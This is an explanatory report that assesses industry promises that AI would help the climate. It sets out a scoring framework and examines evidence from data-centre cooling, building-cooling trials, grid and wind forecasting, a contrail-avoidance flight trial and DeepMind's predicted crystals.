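# Track record of promises that AI would deliver climate and energy breakthroughs

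## What was promised, and how can a promise be checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict, design or write. Since about 2016, AI companies, their leaders and the consultancies around them have promised that it will help limit climate change. They have said it would reduce the energy used by buildings and power grids, find new materials for batteries and carbon capture, speed up fusion power, and eventually cut global emissions by billions of tonnes a year. People also use these promises to argue about how fast AI itself should develop. If much stronger AI would fix the climate, then delaying it would mean more warming, and the electricity that data centres use today would be an investment in lower emissions later. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said openly that he would bet on this outcome.

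The term "AI" covers two rather different technologies. Narrow machine learning, which some reports call "traditional AI", means smaller models that engineers train for one task, such as forecasting wind or screening crystals. Generative AI means large models that produce text, images or code for general use, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Speakers who cite a wind-forecasting model's success as evidence about chatbots or their successors need a further argument, which they often leave out.

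The promises come in three kinds. Savings promises are about running existing equipment better, such as a data centre, grid or cement kiln. Meter readings can show whether they were kept, often within a year or so. Discovery promises are about things nobody has yet, such as a better battery material or a working fusion plant, and checking them can take decades. The general promise is that sufficiently advanced AI will "fix" the climate, with no method specified. Arguments for building stronger AI sooner rely most on this promise, and it is considerably harder to check than the other two.

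### How much is a gigatonne?

The usual unit is the GtCO2e, a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, with each gas counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the world's 2025 emissions at 58.4 GtCO2e, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief (2026). One gigatonne is about 1.7% of that, or six days' worth. The world's power sector, which produces nearly 30% of all emissions, cut its own by only 0.051 GtCO2e in 2025, according to the news agency Argus Media. At that pace, it would need about twenty years to cut its annual emissions by one gigatonne.

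The world total is also less certain than the decimal place suggests. The EU's emissions database, EDGAR, gives 55 GtCO2e for the same year. *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026) reported this as a record, up 0.9%. UNEP estimated a fall of 0.16 GtCO2e but declined to draw any conclusion about the direction. The two estimates of the change from 2024 to 2025 therefore differ by roughly 0.65 GtCO2e and have opposite signs. An AI saving that grew by a few hundred million tonnes a year would not be visible in those totals, so someone would have to measure it where it happens.

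### What the leaders of the industry said

In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the "astounding triumphs" that "will eventually become commonplace", alongside a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. The only date he gave was for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human reasoning, which he said could come in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, noted how open-ended that is, since 2,000 days is 5.5 years and 5,000 is nearly 14. Counted from the essay, the range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038, and Altman didn't say how long after that the climate would be fixed. His reasoning is also partly circular, because he expects these triumphs to come from "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy", and abundant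 energy, if it is clean, would itself be a large part of fixing the climate.

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and invests in climate technology through his fund Breakthrough Energy, came closer to giving a number. At the fund's London summit in June 2024, he told Bloomberg (2024) that AI would "pay for itself" in emissions. He thought it might one day use as much as 6% of the world's electricity, compared with about 2% at the time. Mantel, in *Bill Gates misrepresents the power consumption of AI data centres*, gives a fuller version of the claim, in which Gates says data centres add 6% at the very most and AI will "certainly" bring about a reduction of more than 6%.

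But it is unclear what the 6% is a share of. Bloomberg's figure is a share of electricity, while Mantel's version concerns energy demand. If Gates meant that AI will offset the emissions from 6% of the world's electricity, that is about 1.8% of global emissions at the average power mix, or roughly 1 GtCO2e a year. If he meant a 6% cut in all emissions, that is 3.5 GtCO2e a year, more than three times as much. He gave no date for either.

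That same week, though, Gates told Sky News that AI had so far "played a fairly modest role" on climate (MTV Lebanon, *Bill Gates says AI will make it easier to combat climate change*, 2024). According to a report on the news platform Nordot, he also conceded that the world may miss its 2050 climate targets by up to 15 years. In October 2025, ahead of that year's UN climate conference, he called for climate strategy to centre on human welfare in *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo that Fortune (2025) presented as a complaint about too much focus on near-term emissions goals. He still wanted to back breakthroughs and did not withdraw the promise about AI, but the memo reads as a change of mind about what climate policy is for.

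Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has restated the promise in many interviews. UKTN (2025) reported that in March 2025 he called the idea of AI as a heavy energy user a "misnomer". He reasoned that a company trains a model once and can then run it cheaply and very widely, so its energy use will be "very small" next to the savings. That holds for any one model, but companies keep training new ones. eWeek's *Google's Hassabis* reports a stronger claim, that the gains for climate alone will "far outweigh the energy costs". On Good Morning America he said more mildly that he wanted AI to "help with things like energy" and environmental issues.

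In Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis doubted that collective action would happen quickly and saw no other way to solve climate change than more technology, some of it AI-assisted. He was looking "10-plus years" ahead. His timeline has not shortened since, and in February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a renaissance after a shakeout of ten or fifteen years. That June, at Stanford, he recalled DeepMind's 2010 business plan, which was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". McDowell (2026) quotes him as saying that the plan's broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well".

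Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has put much less weight on energy. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) includes it in a long list of positive uses of AI but concentrates on a few other areas. His next long essay, dated January 2026 on his website, is about the risks of powerful AI.

In reply to Altman's essay, James Temple of MIT Technology Review called "fixing the climate" a promise that "no one is in a position to make". Temple (2024) argued that breakthroughs alone cannot solve global warming, and objected to the suggestion that AI's electricity use today hardly matters because abundant clean power will follow. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that studies automated systems, made a similar complaint about Gates. Its *AI Energy Consumption* uses sustainability researcher Vlad Coroamă's term "Chronic Potentialitis" for an industry more interested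 in what might be than in what is. Elsayed-Ali (2025) argued that predictions like Altman's are wildly optimistic, but that AI can help the world reach important climate targets if governments limit its environmental harm.

Altman also had sympathetic readers. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the stakes were high enough to justify some over-promising, and added that the "vague timelines" lower the risk of under-delivering. He is right about the timelines, but a critic could use the same point against the essay.

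The better defence of the optimists comes from outside AI. Gates pointed out in his 2025 memo that the International Energy Agency's forecast of annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 had dropped over a decade from 50 billion tonnes to 30 billion. He credited innovation, which had made solar, wind, batteries and electric vehicles at least as cheap as their polluting rivals. If cheaper technology took 20 billion tonnes off the forecast once, Hassabis can reasonably hope it can do something similar again. But solar panels lowered the forecast only decades after they were invented, when factories were making them by the million and people were buying them.

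### From a prediction to a tonne avoided

An AI result has to pass through five steps before it reduces emissions.

1. Prediction. A model produces a forecast, a control setting or a candidate material, which is a compound that a computer predicts to be stable or useful and that nobody has yet made and tested.
2. Laboratory proof. Somebody makes the thing and it behaves as predicted under controlled conditions.
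3. A working device or pilot. It runs in real equipment, for long enough to show its faults.
4. Sale at scale. Enough people buy it, at a price they will go on paying.
5. Measured avoided emissions. These are emissions that would have occurred without the measure and did not occur because of it.

Savings promises can usually skip the laboratory, since the equipment is already running. Discovery promises have to go the whole way. Suppose a model proposes a new sorbent, a solid that soaks up carbon dioxide from the air. A chemist makes a few grams and it works in clean, dry gas. A pilot plant then has to push damp and dusty air through tonnes of it, thousands of times over, and pay for the fans and the heat. After that comes the price. Gates told Bloomberg that he pays $200 a ton to offset his own emissions, that the cost needs to fall "well below $100 a ton", and that some companies he has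 funded might reach $50. Even at $100, removing one gigatonne a year would cost about $100 billion a year, and somebody would have to want to pay it. Finally an auditor has to subtract whatever the plant itself emitted. (Taking carbon dioxide out of the air is strictly removal and not avoidance, but a tonne counts the same.)

AI can greatly shorten the search at the start of this sequence while leaving the later steps about as slow as before. A good early result is also weak evidence of eventual success. If a result had a 50% chance of getting from each step to the next, only one prediction in sixteen would reduce emissions, and 50% is optimistic for a new material.

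Results from real equipment also look smaller when measured against a site's total electricity use. DeepMind's best-known energy result, from 2016, was a 40% cut in the electricity used for cooling at a Google data centre. According to figures carried by Nordot, this cut the site's electricity use outside the computing equipment by 15%. Computers use most of the electricity in a modern data centre, so the cut in total use was smaller still. These figures can all be true, but none measures avoided emissions, which would depend on how many sites adopted the system and how dirty their electricity was.

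The steps also show where Hassabis and Temple disagree. Better AI addresses the right problem if the world lacks inventions. But if the world mostly lacks the money, permits and political will to install what it has already invented, better AI at the first step will produce more candidates that get held up at the fourth. Stronger AI might also help with the fourth step by making manufacture or construction cheaper, but that would be a further promise and would need its own evidence.

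### What a promise needs before anyone can score it

To be checked, a promise needs a quantity, a date and a baseline. The baseline is the level of emissions or energy use that the speaker expects without AI, and speakers leave it out more often than the other two. Ten years ago, a promise to cut emissions in 2040 by 10% meant a cut of 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same promise now means 3 billion, because the forecast for 2040 has fallen.

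Baselines matter for two further reasons. One is additionality, the share of a claimed benefit that would not have happened anyway. If an AI controller cuts a factory's energy use by 10%, and a routine software upgrade would have cut it by 6%, then the AI deserves credit for the other four points, and additionality is 40%. The other is the rebound effect, the extra energy use that follows when efficiency or growth makes energy services cheaper or people richer. A factory that is cheaper to run may run longer. The two multiply:

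net saving = claimed saving × additionality × (1 − rebound)

As an illustration with invented figures, if only 40% of a claimed 1 GtCO2e reduction is additional and rebound cancels 25% of that, the actual reduction is 0.3 GtCO2e, before subtracting the AI's own emissions.

For AI, the rebound could extend to the whole economy, because its makers also promise faster growth. Researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management have built this into En-ROADS, a public climate simulator that combines AI's direct footprint, its effects on the economy and possible technological breakthroughs. John Sterman, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that AI by itself "does not solve, and may worsen the climate problem" without sound policies. That conclusion comes from a model and depends on the modellers' assumptions about breakthroughs, which are in dispute. An optimist can use the simulator to test a more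 hopeful assumption and see how large the breakthroughs would have to be to change the result.

Five scores cover the promises of all three kinds:

| Score | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Met | The promised quantity arrived by the promised date, and measurement against a baseline ties it to AI |
| Partly met | A substantial share arrived, or all of it arrived late, or the result stopped at an earlier step than the speaker promised |
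| Not met | The date passed without any substantial share arriving |
| Not yet due | The promise has all it needs for scoring, and the date lies ahead |
| Too vague to score | A missing quantity, date or baseline leaves no outcome that would count as failure |

An obvious baseline, such as last year's electricity bill, will do even if the speaker never spells it out.

On this scale Altman's promise is too vague to score, because it is unclear what "fixing" would mean. UNEP now regards a breach of the 1.5C warming limit as unavoidable. Even in its best case, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8C, and that would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035. Current national pledges would deliver 11 to 15%. "Fixing" could fairly mean closing that gap, which would take roughly 17 to 20 GtCO2e a year of further cuts, or it could mean cooling the planet back down later in the century. On Altman's own range,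 superintelligence might not arrive until 2038, three years after the 45% cut would be due.

Gates gave a rough quantity but no date, and his baseline is ambiguous, so his promise is too vague as well. If he had said "by 2035" and "of global emissions", it would count as not yet due. Hassabis gave a rough date but no quantity for climate. His comparison between AI's energy use and its savings is testable in principle, since both are amounts of energy, but he has never said in which year the savings should exceed the use. Amodei only mentioned energy in a list, which is not a forecast.

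A vague promise can still come true, so this score counts neither for nor against the technology. It does mean that these four men's statements are not evidence of what AI will do for the climate, however well placed they are to guess. The often repeated estimate that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030 gives a quantity and a date, so it can be shown to be wrong.

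## Has AI cut energy use and emissions where it was put to work?

The best evidence that AI can help the climate comes from narrow machine learning used in cooling plants, wind farms and airline dispatch. A February 2026 report by the climate and energy analyst Ketan Joshi, which the Green Web Foundation summarised, found no case of consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Several narrow tools do work, though they usually save less than the most widely quoted figures.

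### Cooling Google's data centres

A data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to carry away. The best settings for these machines change with the weather and the load. DeepMind trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres, covering temperatures, power, pump speeds and control settings. One set of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that recommendations would not push the building past its limits. Human operators carried out the recommendations.

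The 40% figure comes from Evans and Gao (2016). *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* describes the saving as "up to 40 percent" in one paragraph and as a consistent 40% in another. Its chart shows one typical day of testing at one live data centre, with PUE falling when the recommendations were on and rising again when they were off.

The same result came to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the electricity used outside the computers, so cooling must have been about three-eighths of it. The effect on the whole site depends on how big the overhead is:

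whole-site saving = 15% × (PUE − 1) / PUE

Google reported an average PUE of about 1.12 in those years, which makes the saving 1.6% of the site's electricity. At a less efficient site with a PUE of 1.5, it would be 5%. The result was real and useful, but people soon began to misquote it. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* lists it as a 15% cut in the data centres' energy consumption, roughly nine times the actual saving at a site with Google's average PUE.

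Two years later the system began controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) explained that the change was made because operators had found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. The system read the sensors every five minutes, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best safe one to the data centre, where a local control system checked it again. Operators could take back control at any time. The saving in cooling energy started at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months. DeepMind had kept the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. If cooling was the same share of overhead as in 2016, a 30% saving would be about 1.2% of the electricity at a site with a PUE of 1.12.

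The 30% and the 40% are not quite comparable. The 30% is the average saving over months of operation, in energy used per unit of cooling, against each system's history before AI control. Gamble and Gao don't say whether that history includes months when operators were already following the AI's recommendations. If it does, the 30% comes on top of part of the earlier gain. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the AI's effect from other changes, such as new equipment or a mild winter. The operators said the recommendations had taught them better habits, such as spreading the load over more machines, which they could presumably have kept up without AI.

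Evans and Gao said that Google would roll the system out more broadly, a promise it has partly kept. The system reached several Google data centres and saved energy there, though less on average than the headline figure.

### Cooling other people's buildings

The method got a better test outside Google. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-control systems, to adapt it for cooling systems at two sites (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One system cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, observes the results and shifts towards whatever scores best, here the lowest energy use.

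Every five minutes the controller took in 50 measurements and chose 12 settings by scoring about 100,000 combinations and discarding any it predicted would break a limit, such as one on water temperature. It retrained every day on the latest data. One strategy it found was to make the water that cools the chillers colder than usual, which saved more power at the chillers than it added at the cooling towers.

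Luo and colleagues compared the AI with Trane's own rule-based controller. The two controllers ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months at each site, so both faced similar weather and numbers of people. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and occupants were as comfortable as before.

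This design also deals fairly well with additionality. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules while getting the buildings ready for AI, so the AI had to beat an improved version of ordinary practice. Luo and colleagues reasonably infer that it would save more against an average plant. (The tuning presumably saved some energy too, with no AI involved.)

Savings over a full year would probably be less than 9 to 13%. The trials ran in the months between warm and cool weather, and the one for which Luo and colleagues give dates lasted from 19 July to 1 November 2021. The AI did best when it was cool outside and demand was low. On hot days, when the plant uses the most energy, the machines ran near capacity, which left less to optimise. The percentages also cover only the chiller plant's energy, not the whole building's.

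The trials also took a lot of human work. The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, and facility managers had never needed to write such rules down precisely. Luo and colleagues spent a lot of time working them out with Trane, and much of that work would have to be repeated at each new building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as the main evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

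Space cooling uses about a tenth of the world's electricity. Making all of it 9 to 13% more efficient would save about 1% of world electricity and avoid roughly 0.2 GtCO2e a year at the average power mix. This method could save far less, because most air conditioners are small units with a single compressor and little to coordinate.

### Saving a tenth of Britain's energy

In March 2017 Hassabis told the Financial Times that DeepMind was in early talks with National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity transmission network. He thought it would be "amazing" to save 10% of the country's energy usage "without any new infrastructure, just from optimization", according to Environment + Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI* (2017). Business Insider's *Alphabet's DeepMind just hinted at another huge commercial opportunity* had already reported a DeepMind co-founder's interest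 in the British grid after the cooling result.

DeepMind and National Grid were more cautious than the headlines. A National Grid spokesperson quoted in Computing's *National Grid examining artificial intelligence* described "the very early stages of looking at the potential". According to IT Pro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*, there were no concrete proposals. DeepMind said it might, for example, predict peaks in demand and supply so that the grid could use as much renewable power as possible.

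That would be useful, but it is hard to see how it would save 10%. A grid operator has to match supply to demand every second. Because it can't be sure how much wind, sun or demand is coming, it pays some gas plants to run below full power so they can raise output when needed. A better forecast lets it hold fewer plants in reserve, which saves some fuel, but homes and factories still use the same amount of electricity. Britain's average electricity demand in 2025 was about 37 gigawatts (GW), according to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. A tenth of that is 3.7 GW, about twice the capacity of all the UK's data centres. If Hassabis meant all energy, including petrol and gas heating, the saving would have had to be much larger, and most of it would have been outside National Grid's control.

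It is unclear how the talks ended, and there is no sign that a DeepMind system runs the British grid or that the 10% energy saving happened. Hassabis gave no date and was expressing a hope, so his remark is too vague to assess as a promise. Timelines, however, lists algorithms with the potential to cut UK energy consumption by up to 10% among DeepMind's developments for March 2017, as if the company had already built them.

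The grid operator did take up AI forecasting. National Grid ESO's *Former DeepMind expert’s AI tool* describes a project with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that Jack Kelly co-founded after leaving DeepMind, to predict solar output over short periods for the control room. The project began in August 2021. In a 2024 review, National Grid ESO assessed its own skills in data science and AI and planned an AI centre of excellence. The UK government was still gathering views in September 2026, when it opened a call for evidence alongside its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

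In December 2025, National Grid tested software that lowers a data centre's power use on request. Adshead reported in Computer Weekly that the test covered 96 AI chips at a site near London and more than 200 simulated grid emergencies over five days. The software cut demand by up to 40% while critical work carried on. In one simulated emergency, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, the site shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds. Such cuts could reduce the need for backup plants at peak times. But much of the computing presumably happens later, so this isn't the kind of saving Hassabis described. National Grid also values the software as a way to connect more data centres.

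### Wind power that is worth more

DeepMind's next energy result, in February 2019, came from a system that used weather forecasts and past turbine data to predict the output of 700 megawatts of Google's wind capacity in the central United States. Reints (2019), in *Google’s DeepMind AI Can Predict Wind Farm Energy Output*, reported that the forecasts looked 36 hours ahead, which let Google promise deliveries to the grid up to a day in advance. Google said this had raised the "value" of its wind energy by roughly 20%.

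Value here means the money the electricity earns. With invented prices, a wind farm that will generate 100 megawatt-hours tomorrow afternoon might get $30 for each if it sells them without notice, or $3,000 in total. If it promises them a day ahead, it might get $36 each, because the buyer can plan around them. The farm would then earn 20% more from the same amount of electricity, which is why a forecast is worth paying for. This claim also changed in the retelling, and Timelines says Google increased its energy production by 20%.

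Google compared its results with making no advance commitments, but a wind farm can buy an ordinary forecast and make commitments with that. Only the gain over an ordinary forecast can be credited to machine learning, and that gain is probably a good deal less than 20%.

Better wind forecasts could cut emissions in two ways. They could raise wind farms' revenue, which may lead developers to build more of them, and they could let grid operators keep fewer gas plants on standby. Both effects are plausible, but the 20% figure measures neither. Estimating the first would require evidence that extra revenue led to more turbines, and estimating the second would require data on how the grid's backup plants ran.

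### Steering aircraft around contrails

A contrail trial with American Airlines offers much stronger evidence. Contrails are the white trails that form behind aircraft when water vapour condenses on soot from the engines. In most air they soon vanish, but where the air is very cold and humid enough for ice to grow, they can last for hours and spread into thin cloud. That cloud traps heat. By day it also reflects sunlight, which can cancel the warming, but at night it only warms. Scientists estimate that contrail cloud is aviation's largest warming effect after carbon dioxide is set aside. A small minority of flights cause most of it, so sending those flights a little higher or lower could remove a lot of warming while burning very little extra fuel.

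From January to May 2025, Sankar, Dean and colleagues tested contrail avoidance on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe, which mostly fly at night (*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, 2026). The team came from Google, American Airlines, the flight-planning company Flightkeys and Contrails.org, which Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy operates. In Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), the investor Andrew Beebe cites the trial, which he misdates to 2024, as a reason to look beyond AI's electricity demand.

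Google trained its forecasting model on contrails that software had detected in weather-satellite images. The model uses an ordinary weather forecast to estimate the chance of a visible contrail at each point. The team multiplied that chance by the average warming of contrails at that latitude, season and time of day. Flightkeys' route-planning software then priced the result at $50 per tonne of CO2e and counted it as a cost alongside fuel and delays.

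Every two or three weeks, the team randomly assigned each pair of cities, such as Miami and Madrid, to the treatment or control group. The team counted only flights with forecast contrail warming of at least 10 tonnes of CO2e, which left 1,232 treated flights and 1,172 control flights. For treated flights, the dispatcher, who plans the route and shares responsibility for the flight with the pilots, saw a contrail-avoiding plan beside the usual ones and could ignore it. Dispatchers and pilots on control flights saw nothing unusual. The team ran the satellite analysis only after the trial ended.

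| Treated flights | Number | Contrail length per km flown, against control | Fuel per km flown, against control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,232 | 11.6% lower | 0.55% lower |
| Dispatcher released the avoidance plan | 190 | 29.5% lower | 0.30% higher |
| Crew also flew it as planned | 112 | 62.0% lower | 0.02% higher |

All these figures adjust for the mix of aircraft, because the control group happened to have more Boeing 777s.

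Dispatchers released the avoidance plan for 15.4% of the treated flights. Sankar and colleagues report that 7.8% of treated flights also flew it as planned, although 112 out of 1,232 is 9.1%.

Randomisation doesn't rule out bias in the 62% figure, which is the one people are likely to quote. Dispatchers used the avoidance plans less when they were busy, and they are often busy because of bad weather, which may also affect contrails. To check for this, Sankar and colleagues compared the flown routes with those the software would otherwise have suggested. Expected contrail length was 49% lower on the flown routes, so most of the effect seems to be real.

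The 11.6% estimate rests on randomisation, but it looks too big. If dispatchers released the plan for 15.4% of flights, and contrails on those flights fell by 29.5%, the average over all treated flights should fall by only about 4.5%. Chance or differences between routes probably account for the rest. The 95% confidence interval, from 2.1% to 20.3%, includes 4.5%. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the statistical tests treated each flight as independent, even though the team randomised whole routes for weeks at a time and flights on the same route share weather. A fair reading is that the trial cut contrails by perhaps 5% overall, and by about half or more on flights that took the new route.

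The trial could not determine how much extra fuel the avoidance plans used. Earlier studies estimated 0.1 to 0.2% across an airline's flights, but the trial's confidence intervals for flights that used the plans are about two percentage points wide. Sankar and colleagues attribute the apparent 0.55% fuel saving to remaining differences between the groups.

### Converting contrails into tonnes of CO2

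To compare contrails, which last a few hours, with fuel emissions, the team converted the contrails' warming into tonnes of CO2e. They took the energy that a contrail traps over its life and multiplied it by 0.42, because a joule that contrails trap seems to warm the surface less than a joule that CO2 traps. They then divided by the energy that a tonne of CO2 traps in 100 years, which is about 1.4 trillion joules. By this method, 3.36 trillion joules of contrail energy count as one tonne of CO2e.

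Scientists dispute both steps. The 0.42 is the central estimate from a wide range. The 100-year period is a convention, and changing it changes the result a lot, because a contrail causes warming for only hours while carbon dioxide traps heat for centuries. Over 20 years a tonne of carbon dioxide traps only about a quarter as much energy as over 100, so the same contrail would count for nearly four times as many tonnes. Over 500 years it would count for far fewer. The choice of period can't be decided by physics alone, since it depends on how much one cares about warming soon compared with warming later. Sankar and colleagues call the choice of method "a subject of active research".

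By their conversion, the trial's averages imply that each flight that flew the avoidance plan saved about 8 tonnes of CO2e. A wide-body flight across the Atlantic emits roughly 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so even an extra 1.2% of fuel, the top of the interval, would add less than 2 tonnes. Avoidance therefore looks worthwhile over 100 years, though it might not be over several centuries if the fuel penalty were that high. The whole trial saved around 900 tonnes of CO2e counting only the flights that flew the plan, or about 2,000 tonnes based on the randomised comparison.

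The satellite also misses some contrails. One study that Sankar and colleagues cite found that only 42% of the contrail length in sharper images appeared in the nearest scan from their satellite. Another, which used simulations, estimated that contrails visible at some point in their lives cause 97% of the heat that contrails trap in clear skies. So the satellite may miss a lot of contrail length without missing much of the warming.

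Take-up was low mostly for reasons that a better forecast wouldn't have fixed. Dispatchers and crews disliked plans with mid-flight climbs and descents, and dispatchers avoided turbulence. A software feature for using the standard tracks across the Atlantic didn't work with the contrail plans, and the display showed the contrail regions only from above. Many of the plans that dispatchers released were not flown as planned. Some of these problems are easy to fix, and an airline that made avoidance the default would probably get well beyond 9%. But the saving at full scale is a projection until an airline does that.

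### Weather forecasts

The wind and contrail systems both start from a weather forecast, and weather forecasting is where AI has most clearly reached daily use. Conventional forecasts solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while an AI model learns from decades of past weather and then produces a forecast with a fraction of the computing. Open Climate Fix's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting is Enabling the Renewable Energy Transition* describes how a DeepMind model beat the main ten-day forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), long the standard for other forecasts. A year later, a successor beat the centre's best ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes, and could forecast 15 days ahead. The ECMWF has run its own AI model every day since February 2025. DeepMind's partnership with the UK government, which Fortune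 (2025) reported in December, also includes access to its weather models.

AI has delivered the promised forecasts, which are better and need less computing, but its effect on emissions is much less certain. Using less computing per forecast saves some electricity, but weather centres use very little of the world's electricity. The larger hope is that better forecasts will help grid operators waste less wind and solar power and keep fewer gas plants on standby. Open Climate Fix builds short-term solar and wind forecasts for this purpose, combining satellite images with conventional weather forecasts. For that to cut emissions, the forecast has to be better than the one the control room already uses, the operator has to trust it enough to hold less in reserve, and a gas plant has to burn less as a result. Accuracy scores measure only the first of these conditions. A grid operator could measure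 the rest by planning its reserves from the old forecast on some days and the new one on others, then comparing how much gas the plants burned, much as Luo and colleagues tested their chillers.

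## Have the millions of crystals predicted by AI become new materials?

Most of the predicted crystals have not become new materials. When Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals in November 2023, laboratories had already made 736 of them without using its predictions. Critics argue that many of the rest are variants of known compounds or could not exist in the predicted form. In the most careful test so far, physicists tried to make 34 compounds from public lists of predicted crystals and produced three that were wholly new.

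### How a computer decides that a crystal is stable

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. To find out whether a proposed crystal would hold together, researchers calculate its energy, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons. They then compare that energy with the energies of other materials the same elements could form, because atoms tend to settle into the combination with the lowest energy.

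Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy 200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. Somebody proposes A₃B. The same atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two leftover atoms of A, which average 100 meV per atom below the elements. If DFT puts A₃B at 130 below, it beats that mixture by 30 and counts as stable. At only 80 below it loses by 20, and should eventually break up into A and AB. On a graph of energy against composition, the line that joins the lowest points is the convex hull. Compounds on the hull are stable and compounds above it are not. (With three or more elements, the line becomes a surface.)

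A compound can sit on the hull and still be impossible to make. The list of competing compounds may be incomplete, or one of the calculated energies may be wrong. DFT also describes crystals at absolute zero, while most chemists make them in furnaces, where heat can favour other arrangements. The ingredients may also form a different compound first and react no further. Conversely, some materials above the hull, such as diamond, last perfectly well.

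A compound on the hull isn't necessarily new, because databases leave out many compounds that chemists have already reported. It may not be useful either, because the calculation doesn't cover price or toxicity, and estimating whether the crystal would conduct ions or absorb light takes a separate calculation.

### GNoME

DeepMind's system, Graph Networks for Materials Exploration (GNoME), saves time by using a neural network to estimate a crystal's energy before anyone runs the slow DFT calculation. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated candidates in two ways. They swapped atoms in known crystals for other elements, which gave more than a billion candidates, and they also took bare chemical formulas and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms in each. They ran DFT only on the candidates whose predicted energies looked promising,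 added the results to the training data, and repeated the process for six rounds in all. Over those rounds, the share of the network's picks that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80% for structures made by swapping atoms, and from under 3% to 33% for bare formulas.

That is a large gain in efficiency, but these hit rates measure how well a fast calculation agrees with a slow one, which doesn't require making any of the crystals.

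All 2.2 million structures lay below the hull implied by earlier databases. But they also compete with one another, so when the team redrew the hull to include them, only about 381,000 were on it. Before GNoME, the count of stable crystals was 48,000. The new structures displaced at least 5,000 older entries from the hull, and Merchant and colleagues accept that later discoveries could displace theirs too.

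The 736 matches are the best evidence that the method works. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and the team checked whether crystals that chemists had made since then were among its predictions. This is a fair test, and the model did well on it. But the test counts only successes, and nobody has tried to make most of the other 380,000 crystals, so we don't know how many of them would form. Chemists also made the 736 without GNoME's help, so none of those crystals exist because of it.

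The public announcement went well beyond the evidence. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) described the result as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They did not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. They wrote that earlier computer searches had found 28,000 stable materials over about a decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million crystals would take 786 years, so these seem to be years of computer prediction, not laboratory discovery. The 28,000 were also all on the convex hull, meaning they were predicted to be the most stable. The comparable figure for the new crystals is 380,000, which gives about 136 years.

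### Are the crystals new, credible and useful?

In April 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published the best-known audit of GNoME's predictions, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* They proposed that a predicted material should be novel (more than a trivial extension of a known compound), credible (possible to make) and useful (with some evidence of a function). They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online showcase of GNoME's results, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that passed all three tests.

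Some of the failures are easy to see. The full list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, and the two groups together make up about 11% of the list. One entry in the showcase, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that the crystal contains whole fluorine molecules, which Cheetham and Seshadri considered highly improbable.

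The more serious problem is false ordering. For example, TbSmSeO₂ contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly occupy the same set of positions at random. The prediction gives each metal its own positions, which makes the crystal look new. With the two metals mixed, the crystal has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, a compound known since 1960.

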